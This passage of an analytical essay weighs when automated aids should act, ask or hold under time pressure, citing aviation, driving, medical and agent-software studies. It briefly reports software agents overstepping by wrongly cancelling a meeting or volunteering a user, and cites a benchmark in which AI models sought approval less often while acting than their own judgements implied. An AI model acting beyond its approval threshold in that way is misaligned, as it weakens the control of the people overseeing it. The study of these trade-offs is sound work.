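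AI can also cause a surge in cases and change what they contain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written went from almost none to about 90%. Reviewers had more pull requests to check, and the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. Features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. The reviewers had also learned to spot problems mostly in code written by people, and AI-written code may contain different kinds of mistakes.

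Academic reviewers face a similar change. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. This worked tolerably when good writing took a lot of effort. Now one author can use AI to produce so many plausible manuscripts in a weekend that a committee couldn't read them all in a review cycle, and nearly all of them read well.

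Kostakos argues that AI can make familiar cues useless, which is a risk for anyone who relies on recognizing them to check quickly. A reviewer with a hundred manuscripts waiting is likely to depend on those cues more than one with five. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, which would leave them more time to examine the research. The paper does not measure how many bad papers get through.

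## When the machine should act without waiting

When reviewers at a hospital or software company no longer have time for a proper check, the organization can settle for a hurried one, let the aid act alone, or hold, which means doing nothing irreversible. As the check gets worse, letting the aid act or holding can become the best choice, depending on how much harm mistakes would do.

### The cost of checking, acting and holding

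Suppose an aid recommends an action, such as closing a valve, and is right with probability p. If it is right, failing to act costs M. If it is wrong, the best course was to do nothing, and acting costs W. A check has a catch rate c and a false-rejection rate f, and the delay it causes costs D. The expected costs are:

act alone = (1 − p)W

check first = (1 − p)(1 − c)W + pfM + D

hold = pM

The three parts of the middle line are the wrong actions that the check misses, the right actions that it blocks, and the delay. Comparing the first two lines shows that checking beats acting alone only if:

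(1 − p)cW > pfM + D

The expected harm that the check stops has to exceed the cost of the good actions it blocks plus the cost of the delay.

Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time. Failing to act when necessary does 20 units of harm, a wrong action does 100, and delay does 1. A 60-second check catches 80% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of right ones, while a 5-second check catches 20% and rejects 10%. With the 60-second check, the expected harm is 2.95 units, made up of 1 from missed errors (0.05 × 0.2 × 100), 0.95 from blocked good actions (0.95 × 0.05 × 20) and 1 from delay.

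| Cost of a wrong action | Length of check | Check first | Act alone | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 seconds | 2.95 | 5 | 19 |
| 100 | 5 seconds | 6.9 | 5 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 60 seconds | 11.95 | 50 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 42.9 | 50 | 19 |

With a minute available, checking gives the lowest expected loss whether a wrong action would mean a loss of 100 or 1,000. With five seconds, letting the aid act is best if the loss would be 100, and holding is best if it would be 1,000. The same reduction in checking time therefore justifies more autonomy when the potential loss is 100 and less when it is 1,000.

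(The example charges as much for a five-second delay as for a minute, on the assumption that the situation gets worse faster when time is short. If the delay were free, the five-second check would still cost 5.9 in the first case and lose to acting alone.)

If a check is useless, the aid should either act or hold. Acting is better if W/M is less than p/(1 − p), which is 19 for an aid that is right 95% of the time. In the example, a wrong action is either 5 or 50 times as bad as a failure to act, so the aid should act in the first case and hold in the second. The same rule applies when a reviewer doesn't respond: the aid should act if the ratio is below 19, as in veto mode, and otherwise wait, as in approval mode.

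### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An aid that is right 95% of the time may assign higher confidence to some recommendations than others, so the best option can differ from case to case. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, prompted the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

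Horvitz compared the expected value of acting and not acting at each probability. The two are equal at a threshold p*, above which the program should act. In terms of the costs above:

p* = W / (W + M)

If a wrong action does 100 units of harm and a failure to act does 20, the aid should act when it is more than 83% sure. If a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm, the aid should be more than 98% sure. An aid that is 95% sure should therefore act in the first case but not the second, which is why the five-second rows of the table have different answers.

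An aid that can also ask has two confidence thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. The table applies this idea to the two checks in the example, assuming that the aid's confidence doesn't affect how well either check works.

| Cost of a wrong action | Length of check | Hold if the aid is less sure than | Act alone if it is surer than |
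|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 seconds | 54% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 5 seconds | 83% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 60 seconds | 92% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 97.9% | 98.5% |

A person should check whenever the aid's confidence falls between the two figures. When the person has only five seconds to check, that range nearly disappears, and most cases that used to deserve a check should go to one of the extremes.

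Hurry can also move the thresholds by changing how much each kind of mistake harms the user. Horvitz notes that a rushed user loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. But an unwanted action is more disruptive to someone concentrating hard on another task, which raises it. A busy person can be both rushed and concentrating, so being busy doesn't by itself determine whether the program should act.

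LookOut could also do less when it was uncertain. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. If it asked a question and got no reply, it apologised and disappeared, which was reasonable because a missed calendar entry is easy to fix.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating, testing first and doing neither. According to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a final test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. A doctor who would treat the patient even after a negative result has no reason to wait for the test.

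de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review a study that asked clinicians what they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The researchers used the answers to calculate when testing was worthwhile. For a stable hospital patient, doctors should test if the probability of tuberculosis was between 8% and 97%. For an unstable one, the range was 0.08% to 23%, and above 23% they should treat without waiting for a test. The test was equally accurate in both cases, but withholding treatment from an unstable patient does more harm.

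### An engine failure during takeoff

When an engine fails during takeoff, the best choice can change within seconds. Before takeoff, pilots calculate a speed, V1, based on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. They should stop if an engine fails below V1, but if they have reached V1, they should take off and then make an emergency landing.

Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide how to respond to a reported engine failure. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) sets out the model. A sensor reports an engine failure, perhaps falsely, and the pilot judges the report true, judges it false, or hesitates. A hesitating pilot follows one of two policies: trust the alert and treat the engine as failed, or distrust it and treat the engine as working.

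Mistakes lead to three kinds of loss. The pilot may take off when they should have stopped and then have to dump fuel and land, abort a takeoff unnecessarily, or try to stop too late and run off the end of the runway. Inagaki compared the expected loss with the pilot in charge to the expected loss with an automated system in charge, for alerts that come at different times.

| When the alert comes | Who should decide |
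|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who doesn't hesitate can start to stop in time | Depends on the numbers |
| Almost at V1, when only the computer can start to stop in time | Depends on the numbers |
| So close to V1 that neither can | The computer |

Far below V1, the pilot has time to recognise a false alert, and a short delay does little harm. In the last phase, the aircraft should take off whether or not the alert is true, so checking the alert can only make the pilot hesitate or abort by mistake. In the two middle phases, whether the pilot or the machine should have authority depends on how often the sensor is wrong, how often pilots hesitate and how bad each outcome is. The proof therefore rules out giving either one permanent authority, but doesn't establish the exact speed at which authority should pass from one to the other.

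In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), Inagaki had reached a similar conclusion for supervisors of large, complex systems. The paper's model also allowed for operators who distrust a computer's warnings. A transfer of authority, which Inagaki calls trading of authority, is a change during operation in whether the person or the machine decides.

In Flying's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot describes hesitating over a low-speed rejected takeoff because they wanted to diagnose the problem. The pilot's remedy was to follow simple rules set beforehand and to mention recent maintenance in the preflight briefing. This removes most of the deliberation from the takeoff run while leaving the pilot in authority.

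A better display can help too. An "Engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is little time to think. In Inagaki's model, a display that instead tells the pilot "Go" or "Abort" makes the pilot's expected loss equal to the computer's in the last phase. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that these messages were more effective than the usual caution. But "Abort" may be right when it appears and wrong a moment later, so they proposed a display that shows how long the advice will stay valid.

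Even with the new messages on the improved display, some pilots with full authority overran the runway in experiments with a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. There were no overruns when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff once it judged that a human could not start to stop before V1. This supports the model's conclusion about the last moments before V1. The experiments don't measure how often a real computer would take over wrongly, which would matter a great deal on the thousands of takeoffs in which nothing has failed.

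### Warning a driver or braking for them

A warning leaves the decision with the person, but works only if they respond in time. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare warning a driver with braking automatically when the car ahead slows sharply and the driver hasn't reacted. The chances of preventing an accident are:

with a warning = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds in time)

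with automatic braking = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking)

Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. A warning then prevents 66% of these accidents, and automatic braking prevents 94%. Automatic braking can never do worse on this measure, because only the warning depends on the driver's response.

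In safe traffic, both systems intervene by mistake equally often. The probability is:

P(computer reports danger when there is none) × P(computer detects that the driver isn't braking)

The consequences differ, though. A false warning is annoying, while sudden braking on a clear road can cause a crash from behind.

How often danger occurs therefore matters, and these formulas don't include it. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is dangerous and the computer misreads one safe situation in 1,000 as dangerous. There are then about ten false interventions for every real danger. With the figures above, replacing warnings with braking prevents about 0.28 more accidents per danger, but also turns about ten false warnings into false brakings. This is worthwhile only if the extra harm of a false braking, compared with a false warning, is less than about a thirty-fifth of the harm of an accident.

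A computer can make fewer such mistakes if it waits to collect more evidence. But a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond, as Inagaki and Sheridan point out. A system that brakes by itself can keep collecting evidence during some of the time a driver would have needed to respond, so giving it more autonomy can also make it more accurate.

The multiplication assumes that the computer's two kinds of detection fail independently. If one fault disables both, the true figures will differ. This may matter little for braking, because a car can easily detect whether its own brake is on. Detecting that a driver is about to change lanes is harder, because the computer may have to infer it from glances at the mirror.

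Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel, or temporarily ignore the driver's steering. Ignoring the steering prevents the most accidents when the computer is right. But if the computer is wrong, the driver can't override it, whereas they could still turn a stiffened wheel by pushing harder.

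Drivers in a simulator accepted automatic braking well but didn't fully accept a system that ignored their steering, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they failed to do, but resist when it stops them from doing what they want. A hurried reviewer might likewise accept an aid that acts when they don't respond, but object to one that overrules their rejection.

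Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The model assumed that drivers become less attentive during a long, uneventful drive. Significantly more accidents occurred when the system only alerted the driver than when it also braked, either with the alert or after the driver failed to respond. This result depends on the model's assumption, and the simulation doesn't measure how often drivers actually become inattentive.

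### Asking, waiting and buying time

Each option so far has been final, but in practice an aid can ask a person, wait a while, and then do something else. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, write such plans as strings of letters, where H gives a human the decision, A lets the software agent decide, and D buys time. H(5)A means asking a human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the agent decide. ADH means the agent tries to decide first, then buys time, then asks a human.

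Scerri and colleagues developed this approach after their own system failed. At the University of Southern California, each researcher in their group had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings and volunteer its user for presentations. At first, when Friday asked its user a question, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which left other people sitting in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself.

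This H(5)A rule helped but caused new problems. When one researcher didn't answer in time, his Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another agent volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because its learned rule didn't account for the inconvenience to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues explained these failures by subtracting the harm caused by waiting from the expected quality of a decision. A fixed time limit works well if the agent's decisions are about as good as the person's, but very badly if the person's are ten times better. They also calculated that an agent should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the person decide.

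For example, suppose the person's decision is worth 10 more than the agent's, and each minute of waiting loses 1. If the person is equally likely to answer in any minute and takes five minutes on average, the expected loss from further waiting is 5, so the agent should wait. After an hour of silence, the expected further loss is still 5, so the agent should still wait. But if people have now gathered for the meeting and each minute of waiting loses 3, the expected loss is 15 and the agent should decide. In practice, an hour of silence may also suggest that the person isn't there, which is another reason to stop waiting.

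Giving a person more time to reply is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from waiting than it causes. In a version of the model where the harm from waiting grew exponentially, this was most useful when the chance of a reply was moderate, because extra time doesn't help if the person is about to answer anyway or can't be reached.

We can add a temporary hold to the earlier example. If a wrong action causes a loss of 1,000 and there are only five seconds to check, holding permanently causes a loss of 19. A temporary hold that allows the 60-second check would cause a loss of 11.95 plus any loss from the hold itself, so it is the best option if that added loss is less than about 7. If a wrong action causes a loss of 100, the temporary hold is worthwhile only if the added loss is about 2 or less.

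Scerri and colleagues proved that no single plan is best in every situation, and that any given number of delays is optimal in some situation. They replaced the fixed rules with a planning method that weighed the possible sequences in advance. The new Fridays made thousands of decisions over several months, and the team reports that these decisions were consistently sensible. Users could also forbid certain actions or insist on making a decision themselves.

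*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a more recent analysis, considers an AI agent that lacks some information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. According to the paper, another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the combined cost of the person's answer and the wait for it. Suppose a search has a 20% chance of success, an answer costs 4, and each period of waiting costs 3. If the person usually replies after two periods, a search is worth up to 2. If a surge stretches the wait to twelve periods, a search is worth up to 8. The agent should therefore do more by itself when people are busy, at least when that only means looking for information.

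An organisation may also have to decide what share of an agent's actions to review at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a formula for the expected cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that go ahead without review, c is the cost of a review (earlier, c was the catch rate), h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how much unreviewed errors lead to further errors. If β is zero, the organisation should review either everything or nothing. If errors spread, it can be best to review only some actions. In one example, the organisation should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if the harm is a third of the cost of review, but only 8% if the harm is four fifths of that cost.

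This formula justifies more autonomy when a surge makes reviewers' time more valuable. But it leaves out harm from reviewed actions, which is right only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 20%, the organisation pays for each review and still suffers most of the harm.

### Which inputs matter most

When a check takes five seconds, the answer in the main example depends mostly on how accurate the aid is, how bad it is to act wrongly, and how bad it is to fail to act. The table shows how far each input can change, with the others fixed, before a different option becomes best.

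| Input | Value in the example | Acting alone stays cheapest (wrong action costs 100) | Holding stays cheapest (wrong action costs 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy | 95% | Above 86% | Below 97.9% |
| Cost of a wrong action | 100 or 1,000 | Below 290 | Above 403 |
| Cost of failing to act | 20 | Above 5.3 | Below 48 |
| Catch rate | 20% | Below 58% | Below 68% |
| False-rejection rate | 10% | At any rate above zero | At any rate |
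| Cost of delay | 1 | At any cost | At any cost |

A manager who is unsure whether hurried reviewers catch 10% or 40% of errors can still decide correctly whether the aid should act. Misjudging the aid's accuracy by a few percentage points can matter much more. If a wrong action causes a loss of 1,000, an aid that is wrong once in 20 cases should wait, while one wrong once in 100 should act.

Time pressure can also increase the loss from failing to act. If a spreading fire raises that loss from 20 to 100, the expected loss is 50 if the aid acts alone, 50.5 if it waits for a hurried check, and 95 if it holds back. The aid should then act, even though a wrong action would cause a loss of 1,000.

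An aid's average accuracy can also mislead if its errors come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) examined records of AI coding agents and of agents doing other multi-step tasks. For both, a statistical model that took recent errors into account predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. The analysis was exploratory, and it tested the predictions for coding agents on only 52 errors. But errors could plausibly cluster because an agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of that edit.

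Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% just after an error. If a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and a check takes five seconds, the expected loss is now 20 for acting alone, 18.6 for checking and 16 for holding. The aid should therefore stop acting alone, even though it was right to do so a minute ago. Yan and colleagues' model also has to include a penalty for each handover of control.

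### Objections to the comparison

The comparison requires probabilities that are hardest to estimate for rare emergencies. To be 95% confident that an aid is wrong less than 1.5% of the time, an engineer would have to see it handle about 200 relevant emergencies in a row without an error. Few organisations have that many, and simulations may leave out whatever makes the next real emergency unusual.

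How often an emergency occurs can also determine whether the machine should act without waiting. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* compares people and machines by their rates of misses and false alarms, the costs of each, and how often failures occur. Suppose a machine misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, while a person misses 10% and raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the machine is better only when failures occur on more than about one occasion in 1,000. An operator who has never experienced the failure may not know whether it is common enough to favor the machine.

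People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, the calculated threshold for treating smear-negative tuberculosis was a 2–3% probability of disease, whereas most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. This may be because the physicians considered it worse to kill a patient with an unnecessary treatment than to let one die of an untreated disease. If so, they were counting a harm that the formula omitted, not necessarily calculating badly. A designer who compares only deaths would omit that harm too.

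When an organisation doesn't know how bad each outcome would be, it can instead limit how often an AI agent acts alone when help would have improved the result. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the agent ask for help as rarely as possible while staying within that limit. This avoids having to put a value on every outcome, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and a sensible limit depends on how bad the errors are.

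An agent may also fail to follow a sound rule about when to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested AI models on 156 invented scenarios. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the task than when only judging whether a proposed action needed approval. Designers who set thresholds from a model's stated judgements could therefore give it more autonomy than they intended.

Another objection is that the comparison omits responsibility. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If the human must always be in control, automatic braking isn't permissible, however many accidents it prevents. But they also argue that it may be unwise to blame someone who had authority and almost no time to use it. In the example, the loss per case is 1.9 higher when a person stays in charge of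 a five-second check than when the aid acts, and that person would have to answer for errors they had little chance of catching.

The comparison also treats each case separately, but relying on an aid can make people worse at the job later. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students drove with cruise control and a system meant to alert them when they needed to brake hard. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to appear, and the students braked significantly later.

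Such losses can cancel the benefit of autonomy. In the main example, letting the aid act instead of relying on a five-second check saves 1.9 per hurried case if a wrong action costs 100. Suppose the resulting lack of practice lowers the catch rate of the 60-second check from 80% to 60%, which adds 1 to the cost of each unhurried case. Autonomy will then raise the organisation's total costs if it has more than about twice as many unhurried cases as hurried ones. The organisation might avoid this by giving reviewers practice cases, but those also take time.

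A person's catch rate also depends on when they see the aid's advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, hurried people caught 41% of bad recommendations when they saw the advice first and 56% when they had to answer first. If the loss from a wrong action is 125 and the other figures in the example stay the same, a hurried check needs a catch rate of about 46% to be better than letting the aid act alone. A designer who tested only the advice-first version would therefore drop a check that the answer-first version would justify keeping. But answering first also took people 14 seconds longer, and if that extra delay added a loss of more than about 0.6, letting the aid act alone would be better.

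## Systems that take over when only seconds remain

Since 2014, the US Air Force has let software take control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. The pilot has less than a second left to react and may be unconscious, so nobody can check the software's decision. Few systems in service better justify giving a machine more autonomy when time is short.

### The last second before the ground

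A pilot who is disoriented, distracted or unconscious can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012).

Engineers first tried warnings. Air Force Magazine quotes Amy Burns, who managed the research programme, as saying that the F-16 received six different warning systems and the accident rate per flight hour didn't change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early.

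The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) performs the recovery itself. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the software scans the map ahead of the aircraft and keeps the highest point at each distance, which reduces the landscape to a simple outline. It also continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* divides this path into a short delay, a roll to wings level, a hard pull at five times the force of gravity, and a climb.

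The software does not intervene while the predicted path clears the outline. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the margin shrinks. When the path touches the outline, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up until it is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

To find out how late the collision avoidance software could wait, test pilots flew towards the ground at many angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. The designers set the software to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the computer. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) calls the time between the pilots' limit and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget".

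Because of this gap, the pilot's inaction is evidence that the pilot is unconscious or doesn't know where the ground is, since otherwise they would almost certainly have pulled up already. But when a reviewer with a hundred cases waiting doesn't respond, they may not have reached the case yet.

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona blacked out during a hard turn. Air Combat Command reports that he was less than four seconds from death when software rolled his F-16 upright and made it climb. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit writes that the student woke to hear his instructor calling "recover", saw the ground approaching, and started to pull up after the software had begun the manoeuvre.

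### Doing nothing when in doubt

Auto GCAS has three design rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. The software switches itself off if it can't verify its sensors' readings of the aircraft's orientation, according to FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*. The designers accepted leaving some pilots unprotected in exchange for fewer wrong interventions. Pilots can turn the system off, and they would soon do so if it kept interrupting them.

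Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation of the system after a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

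These counts come from the manufacturer and include only successes. A full assessment would also need to count how often the system intervened unnecessarily. Some of the pilots also helped save themselves. The first pulled up harder than the autopilot would have and recovered about 1,300 feet higher. But the software acts so late that probably few of the 13 would have survived without it.

Before the system entered service, more than 40 evaluation pilots had flown a research F-16 through over 2,500 automatic recoveries. Later test crews began with at least four seconds available and worked down to 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

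Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warned that pilots might come to rely on the system and fly more aggressively, for instance by using the arrows to judge how low they could go. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

### How many crashes a safety system may cause

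LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose safety standards for a similar system in small civilian aircraft. They measure its overall effect with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (crashes it can't prevent + crashes it tries and fails to prevent + crashes it causes) / crashes without it

Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. If the system isn't designed to help in 20 of these cases, fails in another 8 and causes 2 new crashes, 30 aircraft crash instead of 100, a ratio of 0.3. Any ratio below 1 is an improvement, but LeClair and colleagues set a stricter limit for crashes the system causes than for those it fails to prevent.

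An activation is a nuisance if it comes too early but needs no correction, and erroneous if it can put a safe aircraft in danger. Nuisance activations should occur no more than once in 1,000 flight hours during normal cruising. Erroneous activations that create a risk of collision should occur no more than once in 100,000 hours en route, or once in 10,000 hours near airports.

Those limits are less strict than they look. US general aviation had about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. If every erroneous activation en route were fatal, the system could double the fatal accident rate and still meet the standard. The proposal therefore depends on pilots noticing the error and disconnecting the system in nearly every case. LeClair and colleagues expect this to work well in clear daylight, but in cloud a pilot would first have to compare other instruments.

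Test flights alone cannot confirm such rates. Being 95% confident that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 error-free flight hours. LeClair and colleagues, whose proposal draws on 61 hours of test flights with a prototype, therefore recommend large numbers of simulated flights.

### Thirty seconds instead of one

Warnings that failed in fighters seem to have worked well in airliners, where crews have far more time to respond. NBAA (2026), a business aviation association, credits terrain warnings with a 98% fall in airline accidents of this type over two decades, though other improvements, such as better navigation, may have contributed. The first three rows of the table use figures from Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*.

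| System | Time left when it warns or acts | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner terrain warning | 20–30 seconds | The pilots |
| TCAS collision advisory | 15–35 seconds | The pilots, within 5 seconds |
| Car collision warning | A few seconds | The driver |
| Auto GCAS | 0.25–0.8 seconds | The aircraft |

People who respond promptly can still miss a step. When an airliner's terrain warning sounded near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots immediately tried to climb but forgot to retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that the aircraft could have retracted the brakes automatically, since pilots almost never have a reason to use full thrust and speed brakes together. The aircraft would then have handled only the forgotten step, and the pilots would have controlled the rest.

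TCAS, which helps airliners avoid each other, instructs pilots to climb or descend but doesn't fly the manoeuvre. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and issues an instruction if one becomes a threat. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. Pilots may disregard an instruction they are sure is wrong, but the other aircraft will then be making a manoeuvre chosen to complement the one they rejected.

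On 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, in southern Germany, to descend because a cargo jet was approaching. The two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) then issued commands for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

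Either instruction alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. The Russian crew had only seconds to choose between two authorities, while the cargo crew had an instruction only from TCAS. An automatic manoeuvre might have prevented the crash, but so might a clear rule about which authority to obey.

US guidance now stresses that pilots must respond immediately and correctly. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the guidance as warning that crews may hesitate because of a controller's clearance or fear of an investigation. The rules also specify when authority returns to the controller after a TCAS manoeuvre. According to Angle of Attack, the controller is again responsible for separating the aircraft from others once it is back on its assigned course and altitude, the controller has issued new instructions, or the crew has reported that the manoeuvre is over.

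Engineers changed the software too. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists three problems with the previous version: flaws in the logic for reversing an instruction, pilots who unintentionally did the opposite of what "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant, and aircraft that strayed from their assigned altitude after that instruction. The new version replaces that phrase with "Level off, level off", which is easier to understand in the five seconds a pilot has to respond. FAA guidance says the new version also reverses instructions better when one aircraft follows another up or down.

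### Brakes and reactors

A car with automatic emergency braking usually alerts the driver first, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond enough. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared US crash records for cars with and without these features. Cars with only the warning hit the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars with both hit it 50% less often.

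This pattern is what the earlier comparison of warning and braking would lead us to expect. Some of the difference may come from the kind of people who buy safer cars, but a much larger study by PARTS, a partnership of car makers and the US road safety regulator, reported similar results in 2025. Automatic braking cut these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It cut crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9%.

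Designers of nuclear plants decide in advance which actions people will have time to take. Under a rule common in Europe, the safety analysis must show that a plant would stay safe even if its operators did nothing for the first 30 minutes of an accident. Any action needed sooner, such as inserting the control rods or starting emergency cooling, must be automatic. For work outside the control room, the period is usually an hour. US analysts may count on faster action if the plant's owner can show that crews reliably finish in time.

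An unnecessary shutdown costs the owner electricity sales but usually leaves the reactor in a safer state, so designers can set the trigger cautiously.

The rule doesn't stop operators from intervening early. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically within minutes. But the operators misread how much water was in the system and cut the flow, and part of the core melted. Even when automation gives people time to think, they may still override a correct action.

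### Handing control back to a driver

Some automated cars do the reverse of Auto GCAS. They drive until they meet something they can't handle, then ask a person to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in different experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet.

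Those times mostly measure how soon a driver first does something, such as steering or braking, but it takes longer to drive well again. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided faster, but their responses were generally worse.

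Giving drivers 2.7 seconds because that is the average takeover time is a mistake, since that figure measures how long they take to touch the wheel and they need longer to understand the road. An AI aid creates the same problem when it handles routine cases by itself and passes on a difficult one just before the deadline, because the person gets the hardest case with the least preparation. If the aid can't hand over early, it needs a safe action it can take itself, such as slowing the car down.

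### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software that takes control can also cause an accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the airflow.

The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Five seconds after the pilots corrected it, MCAS could push the nose down again. The captain of the Indonesian flight countered it more than 20 times before the crash.

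Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The airline crews had a harder task, because the faulty sensor also set off other alarms, including a shaking control column that falsely warned of a stall.

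An assumption like this can hide most of the risk. Suppose a sensor fails on one flight in 100,000. If pilots fail to recover one time in 100, one flight in ten million crashes. If they fail half the time, one in 200,000 does, which is 50 times as many. The software and the sensor are equally reliable in both cases, so testing them wouldn't reveal the difference.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. LeClair and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a reason developers of automatic ground avoidance must count the collisions their system might cause as well as those it prevents.

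### What a general-purpose AI adviser would need

Auto GCAS, automatic braking and reactor shutdown all have a narrow trigger and a response that is nearly always safe when the trigger is right, and all have been tested extensively. They also limit the harm from a false activation and let people regain control afterwards. The table compares Auto GCAS with the original MCAS and with a general-purpose AI model that advises on, for example, medical treatment or computer security.

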